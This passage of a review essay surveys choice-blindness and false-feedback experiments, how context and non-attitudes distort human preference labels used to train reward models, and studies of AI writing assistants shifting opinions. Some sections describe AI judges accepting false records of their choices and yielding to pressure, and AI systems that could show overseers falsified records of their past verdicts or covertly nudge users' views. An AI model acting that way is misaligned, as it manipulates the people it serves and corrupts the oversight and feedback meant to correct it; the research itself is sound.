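The criticism doesn't show that choosing has no effect, and Chen and Risen never claimed it did. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. They also note that spreading appears in experiments where people choose blindly, so the choice can't reveal a preference. But the standard design still can't separate the effect of choosing from the preference that led to the choice.

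False feedback avoids this problem because the researcher decides at random which choices to swap. After a swap, the person believes she chose the option she turned down. Her existing preference should lead her to favour her original choice again, so it can't explain why she shifts towards the option she rejected. Her unswapped choices show how consistent she would have been without a swap.

This protection covers the swapped trials as a whole, but people decide which swaps to accept. They accept more swaps when their original preference was weak, and weak preferences may also drift more on their own. Comparing accepted swaps with corrected ones therefore partly brings back the problem Chen and Risen identified. The safest figures are based on all swaps, both accepted and corrected.

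### Choosing between the same faces again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the Lund card trick with 40 people. Each person chose one face from each of 15 pairs and explained six of the choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. After each explanation, the person rated both faces out of 10. Everyone then chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated each face on its own.

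People picked the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. The 57% includes the third of swaps that people noticed, either during the experiment or in the interview afterwards, so weak preferences on the accepted swaps can't explain the gap. People returned to their original choice 83% of the time when they had noticed the swap and 44% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when they hadn't.

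The swaps also changed people's final ratings. When there had been no swap, people rated the face they had originally picked 1.2 points above the other one, but after a swap the gap was only 0.2 points, mostly because they liked the rejected face more.

All of this took place in one session. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Taya and others that also found a change in people's preferences between faces shortly after false feedback, but no effect a week later.

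### Altered answers before a Swedish election

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with voters near the end of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, with "undecided" in the middle. They then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes or bring back the wealth tax.

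The experimenter watched 113 of the participants answer, secretly filled in a second set of answers favouring the other side, and stuck it over the original. He altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and moved each by about 36 mm on a 100 mm scale. Participants explained about four of the altered answers each and corrected 22% of those. When they made a correction, they always said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick.

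The experimenter then laid a coloured template over the sheet, and he and the participant counted how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. A control group of 47 people went through the same steps with their real answers.

Finally, everyone marked their voting intention again. People with altered answers had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the coalition their false score favoured, while the control group had moved 1.7 mm towards the coalition their real score favoured. People whose false score favoured one coalition more strongly tended to move further.

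The study is best known for a different figure. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of participants were "willing to consider a coalition shift", when polls had found at most 10% of voters open to one. That 48% combines four groups:

| Voting intention before | Voting intention after | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly for one coalition | Firmly for the other | 10% |
| For one coalition | Undecided | 19% |
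| Undecided | For one coalition | 6% |
| Undecided | Undecided | 12% |

(The shares add up to 47% because of rounding.)

18% of the participants were undecided before anyone altered their answers, well above the polls' figure. The 12% who stayed undecided had not changed their position. The false score could have moved at most the 29% who started on one side and left it, and only 10% of participants ended up on the other side. A few of the 29% might have moved anyway, though the control group's small average shift suggests not many.

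The 10% who crossed over moved 71 mm on average, which accounts for about 7 mm of the 15.9 mm average shift. People who didn't change their intention had held it more firmly. Around half of those who weren't influenced by the false score said they ignored it because of their ideology or past votes. Some participants were relieved to learn about the trick, including one who said "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!"

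The experimenters explained the trick straight away, so the study can't show how long the shifts would have lasted or whether they would have changed any votes.

### Argentine voters who did not switch

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports two similar experiments run before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off between Daniel Scioli, the government's candidate, and Mauricio Macri of the opposition. In the first, trained magicians approached 56 people in Buenos Aires with a paper survey. The participants detected 40% of the altered answers they discussed, and then saw a total that favoured the candidate they opposed. Nobody who had named a candidate switched. If 10% of people had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of seeing no switches in a group of this size would have been less than 1%.

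The second experiment ran online, and 3,106 people completed it. A website showed each person four of their answers again, but for 2,472 people it had moved two of the answers across the midpoint. Afterwards 5% of this group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With samples this large, the true effect is unlikely to be more than about three percentage points.

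National politics may explain why the Swedes moved and the Argentines didn't, but the experiments also differed in what people had to do.

| | Sweden | Argentina, face to face | Argentina, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers each person explained | About 4 | About 2 | None |
| Source of the overall score | Counted up from the altered sheet | Counted up from the altered sheet | Supposedly a complex algorithm |
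| Measure of voting intention | Position on a 100 mm line | Named candidate | Named candidate |
| Result | 10% crossed over | None switched | 5% changed, against 3.9% of controls |

The online result is only weak evidence against the Swedish one. The website never asked for reasons, and it moved answers only slightly past the midpoint. Whatever participants had answered, it then told them that an algorithm had matched them with the other candidate. They could reject that match without contradicting anything they had said, whereas the Swedish participants had helped to add up their own scores.

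The face-to-face experiment is harder to dismiss because it copied most of the Swedish procedure. But its participants argued for fewer altered answers than the Swedish participants did. They also restated their vote by naming a candidate, so someone who had become much less certain would still count as unmoved. The appropriate comparison is with the 10% of Swedish participants who switched sides, or perhaps the 29% who left their original side.

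The elections also differed. Argentina's main parties each contained left-wing and right-wing factions, so Rieznik and colleagues couldn't build their survey around a left-right divide. They used statements that separated supporters of the outgoing president from her critics. Some participants said they wouldn't switch because they strongly disliked the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. Any of these differences could be responsible, since neither study varied them one at a time.

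### What remained after a week

Strandberg and colleagues ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, mostly young adults, to test whether the effect lasts. Participants rated 12 policy statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out each answer and confirmed what it meant, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Participants could change any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week, both times before learning about the trick.

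Unaltered answers hardly moved over the week. When people had accepted an altered answer, their later ratings moved towards it, and moved further if they had argued for it. The combined estimates from both experiments, on a 100 mm scale, work out as follows:

| How people accepted the altered answer | Shift minutes later | Shift a week later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | 20 mm | 10 mm | About half |
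| Argued for it | 30 mm | 20 mm | About two thirds |

The immediate shifts fit the idea that people were averaging their memory of the original answer with the altered one on the tablet. In the first experiment, original answers were on average 23 mm from the midpoint, and the tablet placed the false ones about 25 mm from it on the other side. The two were therefore about 48 mm apart, and accepted answers moved by 24 mm, half that distance. The match is only rough, because people were more likely to accept changes to views they held weakly.

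The figures in the table leave out every altered answer that people corrected. With those included, the shift relative to unaltered answers was about 13 mm in the first experiment and 12 mm in the second. A week later it was 5 mm and 7 mm. These numbers are smaller than the table's, but they are better estimates of the average effect of altering an answer because they don't depend on who accepted the change.

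Although the average shift was 5 mm, some answers reversed completely. After a week, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. Among all altered answers, including those people had corrected, about 26% and 27% had changed sides, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered answers. The difference is 10 to 14 percentage points, so a single alteration reversed a person's stated position a week later in between one in ten and one in seven cases.

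### What arguing for the answer adds

Arguing for an accepted answer increased the shift by about half at first and nearly doubled it after a week. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the altered answers (53% and 56% in the two experiments, against 44% and 46% for those who only confirmed them). That difference was not statistically significant in Strandberg and colleagues' models. If it is real, explaining an altered answer helps some people notice the change and makes others believe the answer more. Across all altered answers, whether corrected or accepted, arguing added only about 3 mm to the shift in each experiment, which could be due to chance.

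So asking an overseer to justify a wrongly recorded verdict may fail to expose the error and may also strengthen her belief in a verdict she never gave.

It isn't clear why arguing has this effect. Hearing themselves argue may give people more evidence about what they think, or they may feel committed to a position they have defended in front of someone else. In the second experiment, people spoke for an average of 93 seconds, and those who spoke longer about an accepted answer did not move further. But among people who eventually corrected an answer, those who took longer to do so moved slightly towards the false one. The experimenters had noticed that such people often started defending the answer before backtracking.

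These experiments also don't show whether people's views changed or only their answers. The same researchers asked the same questions a week later, so a participant who remembered her recorded answer could have repeated it to seem consistent. Strandberg and colleagues argue that participants weren't playing along, because they believed the altered answers were their own. But this argument doesn't apply to people who noticed a change and kept quiet, as many did in Tübingen. Researchers could test this better by asking new questions about the same policies, or by giving people a chance to act on their views.

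### Detailed ratings and overall judgments

In Argentina, people accepted altered answers about policy but still supported the same candidate. An American study found a similar separation between the answers people accepted and the candidate they supported. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) tried to moderate people's views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 election. They asked 122 people in New York to compare the candidates on 12 traits, such as experience and diplomacy, by marking a point on a line between the two. For 69 of them, the experimenters moved an average of 8.5 answers per person closer to the middle.

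People corrected only 12% of the changes they discussed. The altered answers gave nearly all of them a mostly "open-minded" score, and 94% justified that score when asked, compared with 90% of the control group, whose scores were real. One participant who had strongly favoured Trump now said that he didn't really stand for either candidate.

But participants whose answers had been altered were no more moderate than the control group when they rated how competent each candidate would be as a leader. The average gap between their ratings of the two candidates was 53 points out of 100, compared with 48 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

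In a second experiment, 498 Americans took a similar survey online. They corrected 41% of the changes, perhaps because people expect websites to make mistakes or because the instructions told them to check their answers. Clinton and Trump supporters were equally likely to accept the changes, and more than 70% of each group justified their apparent open-mindedness.

The online experiment also found no significant effect on overall preference, but its test was weak. Strandberg and colleagues compared group averages on a scale from Trump to Clinton, so if supporters of both candidates had become more moderate, their shifts would have partly cancelled out.

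An overall judgment of a candidate depends on party loyalty, past votes and feelings about the candidate, as well as the traits in a survey. Those other influences remain after someone alters a few survey answers, and they give a person reason to dismiss what the altered answers imply. The Swedish experiment changed some people's overall judgment, but its false score was directly about which side to support. Neither American experiment included a later follow-up, so they can't show whether people continued to think of themselves as open-minded.

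### Strong views and longer periods

As in the earlier choice blindness experiments, people more often caught changes to views they held firmly. In the two experiments with a follow-up, average confidence in the original answer was 70 and 77 out of 100 when people corrected the change, and 56 and 58 when they accepted it. The online Argentine experiment found the same pattern in a much larger group. Participants requested changes to about a quarter of the altered answers when their original view was mild, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest views.

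Even people at the ends of the scale missed many reversals in the Lund moral survey, so Rieznik and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that it is "almost impossible" to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement.

Whether people notice a changed answer also depends on the subject of the question. Supporters of the Argentine government were better at catching changes to answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at catching changes to answers about accusations of corruption. General political engagement did not help people correct altered answers in the Swedish election study or in Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment. People who did well on a short test of reflective reasoning corrected more of them.

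After the tablet had altered an answer, confidence did not predict how far people's later ratings moved. But people may accept an altered answer without fully embracing it. In the online Argentine experiment, people who let an altered answer stand gave it an average confidence of 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength.

There is less evidence about how long the change lasts. The Lund experiments on political views followed people for only a week, and by then the shift in accepted answers had shrunk by a third to a half. Two later measurements aren't enough to tell whether it would have kept shrinking or levelled off. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people's memory of the false answer may have faded, or that their other opinions, friends and usual news sources may have moved them back toward their original views. They expect that further arguments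 for the new position would strengthen it, but they did not test this. Their participants saw each false answer only once, whereas an AI system that stores an overseer's past judgments could show her the same error every time she returns to the subject.

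## Constructed answers in the data that trains AI

When an annotator's choice depends on the wording of a question or the order of the options, the resulting label is slightly arbitrary. Developers may train a reward model on more than a hundred thousand such labels. The arbitrary part mostly cancels out if it varies at random, but if it follows some feature of the AI's answers, the reward model learns to score that feature as something people value.

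### How comparisons become a reward

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each answer has a reward, r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator choosing between two answers with equal rewards picks each with probability 0.5. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability of picking the higher-reward answer to 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. The model therefore allows for inconsistent annotators, who pick the lower-reward answer fairly often when the rewards are close. But it assumes that an answer's reward stays the same however someone asks the question.

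During training, the reward model scores both answers. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the annotator chose. If that probability was 0.95, the penalty is 0.05, but if it was 0.55, the penalty is 0.60. Reducing the average penalty moves the gap between the scores towards the value that best matches people's choices. If people choose A over B 67% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 0.7.

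### What happens when context affects the choice

To represent the effect of context, add a term c to the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + c)))

A positive c raises the probability that a person prefers A, perhaps because A came first or because the question drew attention to its strengths. The table shows this probability.

| Reward gap between A and B | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = +0.5 |
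|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (a close call) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3 (A clearly better) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The same context can reverse the likelier choice in the close call and hardly matters when one answer is clearly better.

Suppose c is +0.5 for half of the annotators and −0.5 for the other half, and the split doesn't depend on the answers. In the close call, people choose A 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 55% without any context effect. The reward model learns a gap of 0.19 instead of 0.2, so it is slightly less confident but still ranks the answers correctly. When the effect comes from presentation order, developers can create this balance by randomising which answer comes first. They can also estimate the effect and remove it. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have been adding a term for order to the Bradley-Terry model since the 1970s.

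Now suppose that annotators in doubt lean towards whichever answer sounds more confident, so that c is always +0.5 in its favour. If the confident answer is better by 0.2, people choose it 67% of the time and the reward model learns a gap of 0.7. Developers can't tell from the choices alone that 0.5 of this gap came from the tone. If the confident answer is worse by 0.2, people still choose it 57% of the time, and the reward model ranks the worse answer first. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't correct it. When developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, it learns to sound confident.

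Real preference data appear to contain such influences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a study in which Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Randomising the order of the answers would not remove that influence, because agreement with the user is part of the answer.

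### Swapped choices between AI answers

Wenbin Wu of Cambridge Judge Business School tested choice blindness in this kind of annotation in *Aligning to Illusions*, a preprint from March 2026. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic.

On half of the trials, participants had to explain their choice. After a pause of 0.8 seconds, they saw a page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". On four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other answer, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read.

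They objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials and let the other 91% pass. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 94%, but this treats the trials as independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because all 18 objections came from 11 people, while the other 39 let all four swaps pass.

Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

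| Content of the written reason | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Objected that the page showed the wrong answer | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly drew on the swapped text. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed a worse answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised that claim as "specific and accurate".

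A third of the reasons still described the original choice. The participants who wrote them may have been working from memory without reading the page closely, or they may have noticed the swap and said nothing, as many people did in the Tübingen experiments. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a final questionnaire, though hindsight may have helped them. So although the 91% is a good measure of how rarely these participants complained, it doesn't reliably show how often they came to believe the false record.

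Their preferences were probably weak to begin with. They were judging short, unfamiliar texts and agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Someone with a firm view about an answer in her own field might well object more often.

Ordinary annotation also has no step in which someone swaps the displayed choice. Annotators pick an answer and the platform records it, often with both answers still in view, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. It is more relevant to systems that show people a stored version of their earlier decisions for review.

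False records sometimes get into training data by accident. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### AI judges with a false record

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The next message congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

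Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. This test was much easier than the human version because the model's original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without reasons, four accepted significantly more false statements. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false statements, presumably by checking the recorded letter.

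Wu also told the models correctly which answer they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Some of the pairs were close enough that a model could reasonably change its mind, but the message gave no argument for the other answer, so reconsideration alone can hardly explain so high a rate. Most of the models were small or dated by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

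### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu tested how much wrong labels matter by training reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. He used two underlying models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion.

Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one in test pairs. He estimated that the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer first. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably not notice a problem.

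The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. If P is the probability that the better answer is preferred, swapping a random share s of the labels changes it to (1 − s)P + s(1 − P). When s is 0.163, a pair with a gap of 3 goes from 0.95 to 0.81, equivalent to a gap of 1.4, and a pair with a gap of 0.2 goes from 0.55 to 0.53, equivalent to a gap of 0.13. Both gaps shrink, but the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped. The steady accuracy is therefore partly good news, because a reward model with a halved margin is less confident but can still rank most pairs as before.

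Random errors still do damage when data are limited. With 10% of the labels wrong, the DeBERTa models reversed about 11% of the preferences that the clean version had learned, and with 30% wrong they reversed about 20%. Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The clean reward model, which served as the standard, gave the picks lower scores as the share of wrong labels grew. With half of the labels wrong, the picks were no better than random ones.

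Even so, the top score from each reward model rose when there were more answers to score. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, though adding answers to a set can never lower its highest score. A developer therefore can't use rising scores as evidence of better answers.

In another test, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, separately, on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close calls flipped 40% of the clean model's preferences, while reversing the clear cases flipped 23%. If the result holds, it would be worrying, because context effects are strongest in close calls. But it needs replication, because it is surprising that wrong labels on clear cases did less damage when they contradict the true ranking more strongly. Wu also reversed every label in each group, whereas annotators who merely guessed would get only about half of them wrong.

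None of these tests measures how many labels in real datasets are wrong because of context effects or false records. Wu estimates that HH-RLHF already had 10% to 15% noise before he changed anything. Commercial reward models are typically several times larger than his and may tolerate more noise, if the difference between DeBERTa and Gemma is a guide.

### Answers without a preference behind them

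An annotator can also answer without having any preference. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on some issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer because someone had asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF and sort annotators' responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI replies. Each pair of scores below shows how one person rated the same reply on two occasions.

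| Kind of response | What it reflects | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demanded an answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment worked out from whatever stood out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
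| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency, in which an annotator judges the same item again later, judges a reworded version, sees the options in reverse order, or judges different items that concern the same value. Poor consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four tests, even if the developer meant something else.

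Ghafouri and colleagues applied their scheme to 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they looked only at inconsistent cases, these figures can't show how common each kind is. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no sensible preference about them. Some of the identical replies may have appeared in different conversations, which could justify different scores.

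The paper's figures for how often people contradict themselves in PRISM are hard to use. The rate is 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in the main analysis, but 55% in a robustness check with a much larger pool. Also, among the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, 70 had different replies, and people may simply have liked one reply better.

### Rewording a harmful request

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording affected the ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

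The average ratings show which differences a reward model would learn. For a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the differences went in both directions and cancelled out, like the random c above. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted ratings in a consistent direction that a model could learn.

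The wordings may not have been equivalent. One of the reactor requests mentioned rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, which may sound more reckless than maximising power output. In the remaining pair, one request was about the degrees of senior executives at Goldman Sachs and the other was about where its chief executive went to college, which are different questions. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and percentages from only three pairs are weak evidence about harm ratings in general.

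### What the filter removes

For their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues claim more in their abstract than the details support. They write there that when developers drop inconsistent annotators, the majority's harm classification reverses for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings shift by over 13 points out of 100. If that were right, the choice of annotators would matter a great deal for safety training.

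The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme more alike than randomly chosen prompts. The average ratio was significantly below 1, so most people's ratings were more consistent within themes than chance would produce.

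People in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than people in the less consistent half. Removing either half would move the overall average by only about half that much, or 6.6 points.

To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took the majority view on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority view changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, but the total of 28 is about that share of a set of 150 prompts. If 18.6% was calculated this way, keeping only the consistent annotators reversed the majority view on about 11% of prompts.

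A more basic objection is that the ratio may penalise careful annotators. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, and someone who rates them differently will have more variation within the theme. Someone who rates almost everything on a harmful theme close to 100 will look very consistent, which could produce much of the link between consistency and strict ratings. In their wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate a request for pupils' personal details as more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. If both belong to the privacy theme, someone who rates them that way will look less consistent by the ratio.

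They acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model. They also find that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance. They reject inattention as a full explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

Ghafouri and colleagues' broader argument is more careful than their headline figures. They accept that preferences can be stable where one response is clearly better, and that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A. A defender of current practice could reply that a better statistical model, with terms for each annotator and item, would handle the remaining cases. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that no such model can extract a value from someone who never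 had a view. They are milder in the abstract that the ICML conference lists for the paper under a different title, where they say only that their framework raises the question of whether developers are modelling noise as signal.

### Judging the same answers twice

Asking the same person again is a more direct test of stability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses to their own queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called it "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

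The participants were less erratic than they may seem from these figures. Someone who picks the same response from a pair 80% of the time will pick it twice 64% of the time and reject it twice 4% of the time, so she will agree with herself 68% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 between the two responses' scores. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the disagreements weren't reversals. The sample is tiny, but strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones, as the model predicts for clear cases and close calls.

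Changing the form of the question also changes some preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of AI responses. The same people rated each response alone from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two side by side. The two methods gave the same preference in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one method showed a preference and the other a tie. In the remaining 12% or so, the methods favoured opposite responses.

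This failure of procedure invariance is milder than the one in the gambling experiments, where Lichtenstein and Slovic had designed the bets to produce reversals. Annotators also chose the first response somewhat more often than the second (43% against 37%), but they had rated it higher when they judged each response separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore attribute the difference to quality rather than position.

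Other measurements show quite stable human judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay in the opposite order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten people rated items under reworded instructions, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier study that paper cites found that agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72 when researchers paraphrased the guidelines. Judging similarity is probably easier than judging which response is better, so the first result may not carry over to preferences.

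Disagreement between annotators is weaker evidence of constructed preferences, because people can hold stable but different views. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71% of the time, and they agreed more often on law and science than on the arts. Without repeated judgments from each expert, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from different values and how much from unsettled ones.

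The design of the annotation page can also affect people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare sequences of actions in a task with a fixed underlying reward. Changes to the interface and to people's training systematically changed the preferences they expressed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because researchers have hardly studied how subtle changes affect the data.

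### Consistent answers can still be biased

A judge can give the same answer every time and still be responding to the context, if the context never changes. *Aligning to Illusions* recounts a human example from Nisbett and Wilson. Shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason.

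AI judges show the same problem on a larger scale. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), language models compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, although repeated runs in the same order agreed closely. The direction of the bias varies between models and tasks. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that AI annotators favoured the second position. Their agreement with human labels rose from 63% to 69% when the researchers moved the response people had chosen from first place to second. Repeating a comparison is therefore a good test of a judgment only if the presentation changes.

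A similar bias could come from the annotators' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stressful or distressing work might shift which responses annotators prefer. They suggest that annotators under strain might, for example, reward intense emotional validation. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, each answer's reward depends on the annotator's state. If these states make preferences vary independently around a stable preference, the effect averages out, but if strain persistently pushes preferences in one direction, the reward model learns the shifted preferences.

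Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they report no measurements of annotators' states. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who label harmful content, and that less is available about people who rank AI responses. If such a shift exists, checks of agreement between annotators could easily miss it, because people under the same strain might shift together and still agree.

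## What AI systems have changed in people's opinions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the wording, set the default or swapped the answer themselves. Since 2023, others have used language models to do part of this, and measured how people's opinions change when they write with a model, argue with one or hear that it agrees with them. The immediate shifts in the larger studies are often around 10 points on a 100-point scale. In the one large study that measured opinions again after more than a few weeks, most of the shift had disappeared. It also matters whether people were given reasons to change their minds, whether those reasons were true, and whether people noticed the influence.

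### Writing with a model that leans one way

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

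The assistants changed people's writing more than their opinions. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for social media in a given sentence, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on opinions was small for both the favourable assistant (d = 0.22) and the critical one (d = 0.19). The survey came in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasted.

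Haste explains only part of the effect on the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds leaned further towards the model's view, but those who took four to six minutes still leaned noticeably (d = 0.34). On average, writers composed 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model's suggestions. The control group had no assistant, which is a weaker comparison than an assistant with balanced suggestions. But the two assistants pushed opinion in opposite directions, so the presence of an assistant alone can't explain the shift.

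Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some got AI suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those who got suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, which would be roughly 12 points if the scale ran from 0 to 100. Reading the list moved people less.

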